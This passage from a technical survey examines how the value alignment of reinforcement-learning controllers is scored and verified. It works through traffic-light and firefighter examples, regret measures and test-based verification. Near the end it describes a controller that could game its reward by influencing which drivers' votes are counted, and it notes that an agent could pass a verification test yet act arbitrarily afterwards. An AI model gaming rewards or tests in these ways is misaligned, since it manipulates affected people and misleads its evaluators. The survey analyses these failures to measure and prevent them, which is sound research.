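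Sierra and colleagues wanted to score norms, which are rules that govern behaviour, such as a tax. A norm changes which transitions can happen. Its alignment with a value is the average preference over all transitions on all the paths that are possible under it, where a path p is a sequence of ℓ(p) transitions:

$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{\sum_{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\ell(p)} \text{Prf}(s_{d-1}, s_d)}{\sum_{p} \ell(p)}$$

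Listing every path is rarely feasible. With five actions available at each step, there are 390,625 possible sequences of eight steps. Sierra and colleagues therefore propose sampling paths at random and averaging over the sample.

They tried this on three tax rules for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 9 and the other earns nothing. They sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds and scored each tax under four definitions of equality. Under the strictest, a step is good if it narrows the relative gap between the players' total earnings. Under the loosest, a step is good if the first player gets richer, whatever happens to equality. When the first player always cooperated and the second chose at random, a tax that rises with earnings scored highest under the strictest definition and lowest under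 the loosest. The formula can use either definition, so a high score for "equality" means little to a reader who hasn't seen which one was used.

Scoring changes also has a side effect under the strictest definition, where a step's score is the gap before it minus the gap after it. The sum of these scores along a path depends only on the gaps at the start and end. If a traffic light were scored by how much each step shortens the queue, any hour that began and ended with empty roads would score zero, even if cars had been stuck in a jam for fifty minutes in between. Scoring the length of the queue at each step avoids this problem.

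Sierra and colleagues also treat all transitions as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. This matters a great deal for a controller, because its policy makes some paths common and others impossible. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) presents a related formalism that instead assumes each action has only one possible result, which is not true when cars arrive at random.

### From steps to a policy

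Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the definition to reinforcement learning. They score the whole transition, including the action, so that two actions with the same result can get different numbers. If aₜ is the number for step t, the alignment of a path is

$$\text{align}(p) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t a_t$$

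The discount factor γ makes the formula work for paths that never end. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average, which stays between −1 and 1.

They then define the alignment of a policy π as the average over all paths from a starting state s, with each path weighted by its probability under that policy. (They call a policy a protocol, and read its probabilities as degrees of recommendation, from 0 for a forbidden action to 1 for an obligatory one.) The main theorem connects this to the ordinary value function. If one treats the alignment numbers as rewards, the probability-weighted sum is an expectation, and the constant can move outside it:

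$$\sum_p P(p \mid \pi)\,\text{align}(p) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t a_t\Big] = (1-\gamma)\,V^\pi(s)$$

When there are several values, each has its own reward function and its own score. Since 1 − γ is the same positive number for every policy, the Pareto fronts for alignment and for returns contain the same policies.

The theorem assumes that the environment is Markov, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A controller's observations may not meet this condition. The traffic light controller built by Korecki and colleagues observes only how full each segment of road is, and cars can be moving at different speeds on two equally full segments. Anyone scoring that controller should use the simulator's full state.

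The proof shows that existing methods for estimating a value function can also estimate a formal alignment score. The simplest is Monte Carlo evaluation, which runs the policy many times and averages the results. Simulation is still necessary because the definition only specifies which quantity to estimate.

### The firefighter example

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the score with a simulated firefighter. Each state specifies the fire's intensity (five levels), the number of people inside (zero to four), whether the equipment is ready, whether visibility is good, and the firefighter's health (four levels), for a total of 400 states. The five actions are to evacuate one person, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, coordinate with other agencies to get the equipment ready, and assess the situation to improve visibility.

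The two values are professionalism (following the organisation's rules) and proximity (understanding how the incident affects the community). One plan is to assess the situation, contain the fire until it is out, and then evacuate all four people. The discount factor is 0.7, and the last column gives the sum of the discount weights for the steps in each row.

| Action | Steps | Professionalism per step | Proximity per step | Total discount weight |
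|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and plan | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.000 |
| Contain fire | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.533 |
| Evacuate a person | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.608 |

Professionalism gets 1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.533 + 0.9 × 0.608 = 2.77, and proximity gets 0.41. Multiplying by 1 − 0.7 gives alignment scores of 0.83 and 0.12. Every action in this world has only one possible result, so a single run gives the exact score.

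To find other plans, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly updates the values of each state from those of the states that can follow it, keeping every pair of values that no other pair beats. It found 50 Pareto-optimal plans. A decision-maker would choose among them by their scores alone, and a second procedure would recover the actions behind the chosen pair. For example, the plan with the highest proximity score has 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity. The procedure checks which first action, followed by some Pareto-optimal continuation, reproduces these scores exactly. Evacuating a person reproduces them, while the other four actions miss by 0.21 to 1.06.

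### How much the score depends on its designers

The designers choose the numbers for the transitions, and small changes can matter. Assessing the situation gets −0.5 for proximity because it delays the rescue. If the designers had considered it neutral and given it 0, the first plan's proximity score would be 0.27 instead of 0.12.

The scores omit some consequences. The plan with the highest proximity begins by sending the firefighter in with poor visibility and without the equipment ready, which in this model lowers the firefighter's health by one level. But an injury lowers neither score unless it incapacitates the firefighter. A fire department that cares about injuries would have to find this omission in the reward definitions, because the 50 pairs of scores don't show it.

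The discount factor is another choice, and it has a large effect on the same plan:

| Way of averaging the first plan | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Plain average of the eight steps | 0.88 | 0.51 |

At γ = 0.7, proximity scores badly because the rescues come last, when the discount weights are small. Raising γ close to 1 does not fix this, because both scores then fall almost to zero. The formula averages over an endless future and counts everything after the plan's eight steps as neutral. For the same reason, finishing early lowers the score. At γ = 0.7, a plan with a perfect 1 at each of four steps scores 0.76, while one with eight such steps scores 0.94.

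A traffic light runs continuously, which creates a different scoring problem. With γ = 0.9 and a decision every five seconds, the first two minutes carry 92 per cent of the weight. If the score starts from empty roads, a queue that takes ten minutes to build up would hardly affect it. A discount factor that works well for training can therefore be a poor choice for measurement.

The definition also does not specify how to combine the scores for several values. Sierra and colleagues suggest averaging them, but note that with other functions the result can depend on whether one combines scores across values or across people first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume only that a plan is better than another if it scores higher on every value, and leave other comparisons to the decision-maker. For the two plans described above, a decision-maker who uses a weighted average should choose the first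 plan only if professionalism gets more than about 64 per cent of the weight.

### Averages and the outcomes behind them

Policy alignment is an average over runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs differ. Sierra and colleagues noticed a version of this problem and suggested that the variance of the preferences might be informative, since some people may prefer steady improvement to fluctuation.

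Whether the spread matters depends on the choice, introduced in the first section, between computing utility after averaging over runs and computing it before. With G for the return of a run and u for utility, the two options are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

The first is the utility of the expected return, and the second is the expected utility of the return. The two can rank policies in opposite orders unless utility is a weighted sum. Suppose a driver's utility is minus the square of the wait in minutes. Under one policy the driver always waits two minutes, and under another the driver waits three minutes half the time and not at all otherwise.

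| Policy (invented) | Average wait | Utility of the average wait | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| 0 or 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | −2.25 | −4.50 |

The uncertain policy gives a shorter average wait, but the certain policy will annoy the driver less on a typical day.

Using a policy often justifies the first calculation only if returns accumulate from run to run, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). That condition fails if each occasion counts separately. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who has to get to work on time, so a short average journey doesn't make up for the days when the journey is too long. The commuter might also want to know the probability of arriving late, which neither calculation gives.

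*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third possibility, which is to compute utility at every time step and add up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t u(R_t)\Big]$$

Here Rₜ is the vector of rewards at step t. This suits cases where a combination of rewards is good or bad at the moment it happens, such as a dangerous situation that a good average later cannot make up for.

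The open question of how to combine values therefore includes whether to combine them at every step or after averaging each one over some period. Suppose utility is the lower of two scores, and a traffic light scores (1, 0) when it acts only to reduce stops and (0, 1) when it acts only to reduce waits. If it spends half of every hour on each, the lower score is 0 at every step, but the hourly average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a utility of 0.5. If it alternates between whole hours of each, the lower score is 0 even for hourly averages, and only the average over many hours gives 0.5. Anyone who publishes an alignment score has to specify whether the scores were averaged before they were combined, and over what period.

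For a traffic light, even the utility of a single run may be too coarse. A run in the 2023 experiment was an hour of traffic, but a driver experiences one crossing. An hour in which every car waits 30 seconds has the same total waiting time as an hour in which half the cars wait a minute and the rest don't wait. To distinguish the two, the measure has to compute utility from each driver's wait.

### Why a voting controller's Q-values overstate its performance

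Adding up the two networks' predicted returns, weighted by the votes, would give the voting controller too high a score, because each return is predicted as if that network alone made every later decision (see the first section).

At the invented intersection from the first section, the best possible score is 1 for stops, which requires never switching, and 1 for waits, which requires constant switching. With equal weights, the two predictions add up to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. But the light can't do both, and the best available policy, the mixed one, has a utility of 0.65.

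Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that this error always goes in the same direction. If network j has weight wⱼ, then

$$\sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(s,a)$$

The left side uses each network's own highest-valued action, while the right side uses one action for all the networks, as the real controller does. The Q-values use the left side for every future step, so they overestimate what the combined controller can achieve, especially where the networks' highest-valued actions differ.

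This can make the controller behave badly as well as distort its score. Laroche and colleagues give an example with two goals, each worth a reward of 1, where reaching either one ends the run. The controller can go to the first goal, go to the second, or stay where it is. Going to either goal is worth 1. Staying earns nothing immediately, but each network's Q-value for staying counts the reward for reaching its own goal one step later. With γ = 0.9, these Q-values sum to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the controller stays. The values are the same at every step, so it stays forever and its actual return is 0, not the predicted 1.8.

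Laroche and colleagues prove that the controller can't get stuck if, for every network, no action is worse than losing a turn. The proof doesn't cover the traffic light, because its rewards are all penalties and the condition fails whenever Q-values are negative. The light won't necessarily get stuck, though. Laroche and colleagues note that a controller of this kind had beaten several standard methods on a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, but in their own tests on that game it became very unstable when they added noise.

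Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars addressed the problem in 2003, in work on what they called Q-decomposition, by having each part of the system learn the value of the actions the whole system takes, not of those it would take alone. Laroche and colleagues studied the same method and showed that the summed values satisfy the correct equation for the combined problem, although learning is not guaranteed to converge in general. In their tests, the method scored about as well as the original one and coped with noise.

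One can score a trained controller by running it again with its policy fixed and recording the rewards for each objective. For the voting controller, the simulation has to include voters as well as cars, because the same traffic can lead to a different action when different drivers are present. The score therefore depends on who the drivers are and how they vote.

### Designing rewards that guarantee alignment

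One can try to design the rewards so that any policy that maximises them is aligned, instead of scoring a policy after training. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It builds on *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), which dealt with a single moral value. In the 2022 paper, the agent loses a point for each norm it violates and gains up to a point for each praiseworthy action. The guarantee of alignment holds only if some policy avoids every violation and also earns the most praise possible. Such a policy existed in the paper's test, where an agent that found garbage in its way could carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at someone. There would be no such policy at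 a busy intersection with one norm against making cars stop and another against making them wait.

The version for several values avoids this condition by ranking them. A policy counts as ethical if it does best on the most important value, with ties broken by the next value, and so on down the ranking. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), an earlier paper by much of the 2026 team, proves as its main theorem that in any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes every policy with the highest weighted return ethical in this sense.

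The proof begins with two values. In a finite environment, any policy that isn't the best on the higher value falls short by at least some minimum, and it can gain only a limited amount on the lower value. If the weight on the higher value exceeds the largest ratio of gain to loss, giving up some of the higher value for more of the lower one always reduces the total weighted reward. With more than two values, the proof merges the lower ones into a single weighted reward and repeats the argument. To find the weights, the algorithm computes all policies that are best for some set of positive weights, picks the ethical one, and solves a linear program for weights under which that policy beats the rest.

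The 2023 experiment used a small grid with a self-driving car, pedestrians and bumpy patches of road. The values, in order of priority, were safety, comfort and achievement (reaching the destination quickly). A policy that maximised only achievement scored 10 on it but lost 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. With the computed weights, a basic learning algorithm found the ethical policy, which scored 6 on achievement and lost nothing on the other two.

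The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, in the order in which the paper lists the rewards. Safety, the most important value, has the lowest weight. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps on this grid, and the weights only have to make hitting either unattractive. But hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. If the map changed so that the car had to do one or the other, the weighted penalty would be 5.5 for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the bump. The guarantee covers only the environment used to compute the weights, so a new environment needs new weights.

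Computation time also rises steeply with the number of values. On an artificial grid with seven cells in each direction and one dimension per value, the computation took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven.

Ranking values assumes a lot about what people want, because the smallest gain on a higher value outweighs any loss on a lower one. At the invented intersection, if reducing stops ranks above reducing waits, permanent green is the only ethical policy. An optimal learner will choose that policy whenever the weight on stops is more than 1.75 times the weight on waits. Korecki and colleagues set out to prevent this outcome.

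The theorem also covers only optimal policies. The basic algorithm found the optimum on the car grid, but a deep Q-network trained on heavy traffic may not, and the theorem does not quantify how far the network's policy falls short.

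## How far does the controller fall short of what stakeholders could have had?

A utility of 0.62 means little until one knows what else was possible. If the best available policy would have given the same person 0.63, the controller is doing well. If it would have given 0.95, the controller is wasting about a third of what that person could have had. Regret measures this gap. For a stakeholder g and a set Π of available policies, it is the utility of the best policy in the set minus the utility of the policy π in use:

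$$\text{Regret}_g(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} u_g(\pi') - u_g(\pi)$$

At the invented intersection, group 1's best option is never switching, which gives it a utility of 0.80. The mixed policy gives it 0.62, so the mixed policy's regret for group 1 is 0.18. Group 2's best option is constant switching, which gives it 0.80, while the mixed policy gives it 0.68, a regret of 0.12. Never switching has a regret of 0 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 2. Combining a policy's two regrets into one number requires a rule for weighing one group's loss against the other's.

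### Short of what?

Regret depends on which policies are available, so it can change even when the traffic light's behavior does not. Suppose an engineer finds a fourth policy that scores 0.9 on stops and 0.6 on waits, which gives group 1 a utility of 0.84. The mixed policy's regret for group 1 then rises from 0.18 to 0.22. If the city instead rules out never switching the light, as any real city would, the mixed policy becomes the best available for group 1, and its regret falls to 0.

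The rise is useful information because drivers could have something better. The fall is justified only if group 1 has to accept the ban. A manufacturer that leaves good policies out of the set can report low regret for a poor controller.

Hayes and colleagues note that computing the complete set of optimal policies is often infeasible, and suggest using a reference set instead, such as the pooled results of every algorithm in a comparison. The best policy in a reference set can't beat the true best, so this version of regret is only a lower bound, but it can still be informative. In the 2023 traffic experiment, the network with the Cobb–Douglas reward had fewer stops and shorter waits than the proportional voting controller at both low demand levels. The voting controller therefore had positive regret at those levels for every driver whose utility is a weighted sum of stops and waiting time,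 whatever the weights.

Two groups also don't cover everybody. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) reports the maximum utility loss, which is the largest gap over all possible weights. If L is the set of policies an algorithm has learned and v*ᵥᵥ is the best possible utility for someone with weights w, then

$$MUL(L) = \max_{w} \Big( v^*_w - \max_{\pi \in L} v^{\pi}_w \Big)$$

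For an algorithm that learned only the mixed policy, the maximum utility loss is 0.40, for a driver who cares only about stops. But the inner maximum has the same flaw as the one in the expected utility metric. For the controller with reversed wiring, the maximum utility loss is only 0.15, while each group's regret is 0.60. Detecting this requires computing regret from the policy the controller actually runs for each set of weights.

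Regret also has no natural unit, since doubling every reward doubles it without changing any behaviour. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide it by the gap between the best policy and a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{Normalised regret} = \frac{V^* - V^{\pi}}{V^* - V^{\text{random}}}$$

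A value of 0 is optimal, and 1 is no better than chance. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides by the gap between the best and the worst choice instead. The table shows both measures for the mixed policy, assuming a light that picks a direction at random scores 0.3 on stops and 0.6 on waits.

| Regret of the mixed policy (invented) | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
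| Original three policies | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| With a fourth policy scoring (0.9, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| With never switching ruled out | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Original regret as a share of the gap from best to worst | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Original regret as a share of the gap from best to random | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The last row reverses the order of the groups. A random light already gives group 2 fairly short waits, so a small loss is a larger share of the improvement that was possible for them.

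A city may care more about whether a new controller beats its existing signal. Trinh and colleagues also propose a measure for this, which divides the gain over a baseline policy by the baseline's value. It would mislead at an intersection, where rewards are penalties and values are negative. If the old signal has a value of −100 and the new one −80, the formula gives 20/(−100), so the improvement appears as a 20 per cent deterioration. Dividing by the absolute value fixes the sign, but the percentage still depends on where zero is set on the value scale.

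Errors in the estimated weights can also cause regret. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proves that if scores lie between −1 and 1, and the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights add up to at most ε, then choosing by the estimated weights causes a regret of at most 2ε. This is because the errors can change the estimated value of the chosen option by at most ε and that of the best option by at most ε.

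Low regret on one set of policies does not, however, show that the learned weights are accurate, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out. Regret can rise when the options change. Suppose a driver's true weights are (0.65, 0.35) and an engineer believes they are (1, 0). With the original three policies, never switching is best under both sets of weights, so the mistake causes no regret. When the fourth policy is added, it would give the driver 0.795, but the engineer still chooses never switching, which gives 0.65, so the regret is 0.145.

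### Every state or the average state

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues build a definition of alignment on regret. A policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state s,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon$$

Here R is the human's reward function, and V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s under R. When ε = 0, the policy is exactly aligned, meaning it acts as well as possible from every state.

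Trinh and colleagues average regret over starting states instead, which can give a much lower figure than the worst case. Suppose a traffic light has a regret of 0.01 from 99 per cent of starting states and 0.90 from the other 1 per cent, which occur just after a concert. Its average regret is about 0.019, but it is ε-value aligned only if ε is at least 0.90. The average would mislead drivers leaving the concert. But if the worst starting state is a kind of gridlock that the light always prevents, the definition penalises the light for a state nobody will experience.

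*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* also reports a worst case, but divides the largest regret in any situation by the largest range of utilities in any situation, which may be a different one. If the largest range is 1, a rule that makes the worst possible choice where only 0.1 is at stake scores 0.1 for that choice. This keeps trivial decisions from dominating the measure, but it also gives little weight to the losses of people who only face small stakes.

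Unlike a count of wrong actions, regret reflects how much each one matters. One can write it as a sum of what each action gives up:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each term is the value lost by taking action aₜ at step t if every later action were optimal. So if no action loses more than δ, regret from any state is at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

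Checking this state by state is rarely practical. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that the number of states can be prohibitively large for tasks like autonomous driving. Analysing the network directly is not easy either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. The paper acknowledges that this result does not make every restricted system hard to verify.

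### A driving test for agents

Brown and colleagues looked for a restriction under which a few questions, as in a driving test, are enough to verify how an agent behaves everywhere. Their exact test assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward function of its own, and that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. At an intersection, the features could be minus the number of stops and minus the waiting time, and the reward weights would then be preference weights.

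The tester first works out the human's best policy and its feature counts. The feature counts Φ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. Multiplying each total by the human's weight for that feature and adding the results gives the Q-value, w · Φ(s, a).

Next, the tester compares an optimal action a in each state with every suboptimal action b. An agent with weights w′ shares the human's view of the two actions if

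$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

The weight vectors that satisfy one such condition form a half-space, which is half of the space of possible weights. The aligned reward polytope is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. An agent with weights in this region behaves optimally by the human's standards, because under those weights, changing the action in any single state makes the human's best policy worse, and a policy that no such change can improve is optimal.

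Here are four situations at an intersection. The human's weights are those of group 1, 0.8 for stops and 0.2 for waits. The third column shows what the better action gains or loses on each feature compared with the other action. In the first situation, for example, keeping the light green reduces stops by 3 units and increases waiting by 4 units.

| Situation (invented) | Better action for group 1 | Difference (stops, waits) | Required ratio of stops weight to waits weight |
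|---|---|---|---|
| Steady flow on green, one car at red | Keep | (3, −4) | More than 1.33 |
| Long queue at red | Switch | (−2, 12) | Less than 6 |
| Light traffic on green, a few cars at red | Switch | (−1, 10) | Less than 10 |
| Dense group of cars approaching the green light | Keep | (4, −2) | More than 0.5 |

The last two conditions follow from the first two, so the tester can drop them. The first two allow a wedge of weights with ratios between 1.33 and 6, or a stops weight between about 0.57 and 0.86 if the weights sum to one. Group 1's ratio of 4 falls within this range.

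Finally, we insert the agent's weights into the two conditions. An agent with weights of (0.7, 0.3) passes, since 3 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.9 and −2 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.3 = 2.2 are both positive. It behaves as group 1 wants in these situations, even though its weights differ from group 1's. An agent with (0.5, 0.5) fails the first condition and would switch for a single car, while one with (0.9, 0.1) fails the second and would keep the long queue waiting.

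With two features, two conditions are enough however many states there are, because a wedge has only two edges. With three or more features, the polytope can have many more sides, so the test can need many more conditions. An exact test also fits only one set of preferences. If group 2 wants the light to switch for the single car, no controller can pass both groups' tests, and we can only aim for a small ε for each group.

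### What the tester may ask

Brown and colleagues prove that exact verification is also possible when the agent's weights are unavailable, using any of three other kinds of query. The tester can ask for the agent's reward in particular states. With two features, the rewards in two suitably different states give two equations, which determine the two weights. The tester can also ask for the agent's values and Q-values, since subtracting the discounted value of the next state from a Q-value leaves the reward. Or the tester can ask which of two runs the agent prefers. For example, a pair of runs whose feature totals differ by (3, −4) checks the first condition in the table.

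Asking an agent only for actions cannot give exact verification, because each answer shows that the action is among the agent's favourites but not that it is the only one. In the extreme case, an agent with weights of (0, 0) is indifferent between all actions, so it may answer every test question correctly and then do anything on the street. More realistic agents can be indifferent in one situation. For example, an agent with a ratio of exactly 4 to 3 is indifferent about the single car.

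Many controllers can only be observed acting, though, and for these black-box policies Brown and colleagues propose three heuristics. Each selects a few states and checks whether the agent takes an action that is optimal for the human:

- One uses critical states, where the best action's Q-value is far above the average.
- Another uses the states along demonstrations chosen to teach the human's reward in as few examples as possible.
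- A third uses the states behind the necessary conditions of the polytope, which in the table are the single car and the long queue.

Critical states are better for avoiding disasters, and the polytope's states are better for detecting slightly wrong weights. Under group 1's weights, the wrong action is worse than the right one by 2.8 with the dense group of cars, 1.6 with the single car, 1.2 in light traffic and 0.8 with the long queue. The dense group is therefore the most critical situation, but every agent that passes with the single car also passes there. The long queue is the least critical and might fall below the threshold, even though it is the only one of the four where an agent with weights of (0.9, 0.1) fails.

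Brown and colleagues also prove that, under strong assumptions, an agent's behaviour in two test environments can verify ε-value alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and reward. This result seems to remove the need for long tests.

Two environments can be enough to determine, within narrow limits, how much an agent values every state. In a simple construction, each state in both environments offers a choice between staying there forever and entering a lottery between the best and the worst state. In the first environment, the human values the lottery slightly less than staying, so an aligned agent stays. In the second, the human values the lottery slightly more, so an aligned agent enters it.

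But the tester must know the human's reward exactly and be able to build any environment, and the agent must plan perfectly in each one. Each "question" also requires the agent to make a choice in every state. A traffic-light network that reads six occupancy levels can't be expected to give a meaningful answer in an environment where turning West–East green starts a lottery.

### What the tests achieved in 2021, and what followed

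When the human's reward was explicit, the exact tests classified every agent correctly. The theory guarantees this for agents that meet its assumptions, so the result mostly confirms the mathematics. In simulated driving, Brown and colleagues elicited 100 preferences and built a six-question test from them. In a pilot with real people, accuracy was 72 per cent. Accuracy gives equal weight to failing an aligned agent and passing a misaligned one, but passing a misaligned controller is much worse on a public road.

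The drop from perfect to 72 per cent came with the move from known rewards to real people's preferences, and later work has concentrated on the uncertainty about those preferences. Trinh and colleagues start from demonstrations of the right behaviour and compute which reward functions could explain them. They calculate the policy's normalised regret under many of these reward functions and stop collecting demonstrations once a high percentile of the regret values falls below a threshold.

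Eleven participants tested the method by teaching agents in a gridworld and a driving simulation until the agent had enough demonstrations, using a regret threshold of 0.3. The method needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of gridworld states. A rule that stopped when the learned policy no longer changed needed 45 per cent, and one that checked the policy against held-out demonstrations needed 64 per cent. Participants rated how well the resulting policies matched their intentions at 4.31 out of 5 for the method, 3.47 for the unchanged-policy rule and 4.00 for the held-out rule, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. Fourteen per cent of the participants' gridworld demonstrations were suboptimal under the rewards they were teaching.

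*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the half-space conditions to several environments. It proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous when another environment exposes differences between features that the first one doesn't. Suppose emissions at a flat intersection are always 0.8 times the number of stops. No choice there can separate the weight on stops from the weight on emissions, because behaviour depends only on the stops weight plus 0.8 times the emissions weight. On a steep hill, where one stop by a truck causes far more emissions than one by a car, two agents that behaved identically at the flat intersection may behave differently. This is compatible with the two-environment theorem, because there the tester can design environments in which all the relevant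 differences appear.

Larian and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that selects the environments exposing the most new conditions before selecting the most informative feedback within them. They generated 50 environments in each of two simulated domains, held out 10, and measured regret on those. The algorithm achieved zero regret in the gridworlds and nearly zero in a domain with lava to avoid. Spreading the same number of queries evenly across environments left substantially more regret. When the feedback took the form of demonstrations, the algorithm needed only about five environments on average.

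Their results also help show which questions to ask. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies many conditions on the reward. With unlimited queries, comparisons between runs narrowed them most. Random comparisons did poorly in the lava domain, since two random runs rarely differ in how much lava they touch. Random pairs of traffic recordings would have the same weakness if few recordings contained a queue long enough for stakeholders to disagree about.

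These papers still assume one true reward. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops that assumption and examines whether one system can meet many different requirements drawn from a population, which is closer to the problem of controlling a traffic light.

### Testing a controller that follows votes

Korecki and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' work as a way to "verify and quantify" an agent's alignment but did not apply it to their traffic light. The exact test would not have suited the traffic light, because it requires an agent that is rational for one reward with fixed weights. Under majority voting, the traffic light's weights can jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between two decisions.

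Freezing the votes is the simplest remedy. The tester holds the mix at, say, 80 per cent for stops, treats (0.8, 0.2) as the human's weights, and measures regret or runs the test for that mix before moving to the next. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (2020) defines regret in this spirit for a learner that receives new preference weights w^k in each episode k:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V^*(w^k) - V^{\pi_k}(w^k) \Big)$$

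The learner has to match the best policy for each episode's preference weights, so the baseline changes with the preferences. This baseline suits an operator who sets a priority in the morning and keeps it until evening.

Regret measured under a frozen mix of votes does not suit votes that change during a run. Suppose a queue is standing at red. Drivers who vote for fewer stops assign a penalty of 2 to switching the light now and 0 to leaving the queue. Drivers who vote for shorter waits assign 0 to switching and 5, by the next decision, to leaving the queue. A controller that acts optimally for each frozen mix leaves the queue while stops voters are in the majority. If waits voters then take over, the total penalty is 5, whereas switching at once would have kept it to 2. The controller therefore has a regret of 3 when the majority changes, even though it has none under either frozen mix.

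Even with frozen votes, the 2023 controller probably fails the rationality assumption, because the Q-values of its two networks describe different policies. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that a weighted sum of Q-values is exact if every Q-value describes the same policy. According to *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars), the whole system reaches the optimal policy if each part learns with the Sarsa algorithm instead of ordinary Q-learning. Retraining the two networks this way and removing the softmax would bring the controller closer to the kind of agent the test applies to.

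There is a tempting shortcut. If q(s, a) is the total by which the controller ranks its actions, one can define a reward that makes it optimal:

$$r'(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_b q(s',b)\big]$$

Every controller that picks the action with the highest total is therefore rational for some reward. But r′ doesn't have to be a weighted sum of stops and waits, and without shared features the tester can no longer use the half-space conditions to infer anything about situations outside the test.

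Adding the votes to the state deals with changing weights more directly. If p is the share of drivers now voting for fewer stops, the reward becomes

$$r(s, p) = p \, r_{\text{stops}} + (1-p) \, r_{\text{waits}}$$

This is one fixed function of the traffic and the votes. To test whether a controller follows it, one can multiply each of the two rewards by p and by 1 − p, which gives four features: p·stops, (1 − p)·stops, p·waits and (1 − p)·waits. The intended weights, in that order, are (1, 0, 0, 1). A controller that follows the votes in reverse has weights of (0, 1, 1, 0), and one that ignores them has equal weights on all four. A polytope test in this larger space can therefore detect faults that only show up when preferences change.

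Preference-conditioned controllers come close to this, but they may still treat the weights as fixed. For example, the update rule in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) uses the same weights from one step to the next, so the learned values do not account for future changes in the vote. To account for them, the tester and the controller both need a model of who will arrive at the intersection and how they will vote.

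The larger state also creates an incentive that the frozen test doesn't have. The light determines which drivers stay on the incoming roads, and therefore who votes. If short waits are hard to provide in heavy traffic, a controller can raise its reward by quickly letting through drivers who vote for short waits and holding back those who vote for fewer stops, whose objective is easier to satisfy. Its measured regret would then be low partly because it had influenced which votes were counted. Fixing the sequence of votes in advance, and using it for both the controller and the best policy it is compared with, removes this incentive from the measurement, but a deployed controller trained on this reward would still have it.

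## How do we know that the reward functions express what stakeholders want?

The scores described so far (utility, regret and the policy alignment score) all come from adding up rewards, so a mistake in the reward functions carries over into each of them. Running more simulations makes the scores more precise but does not correct the mistake.

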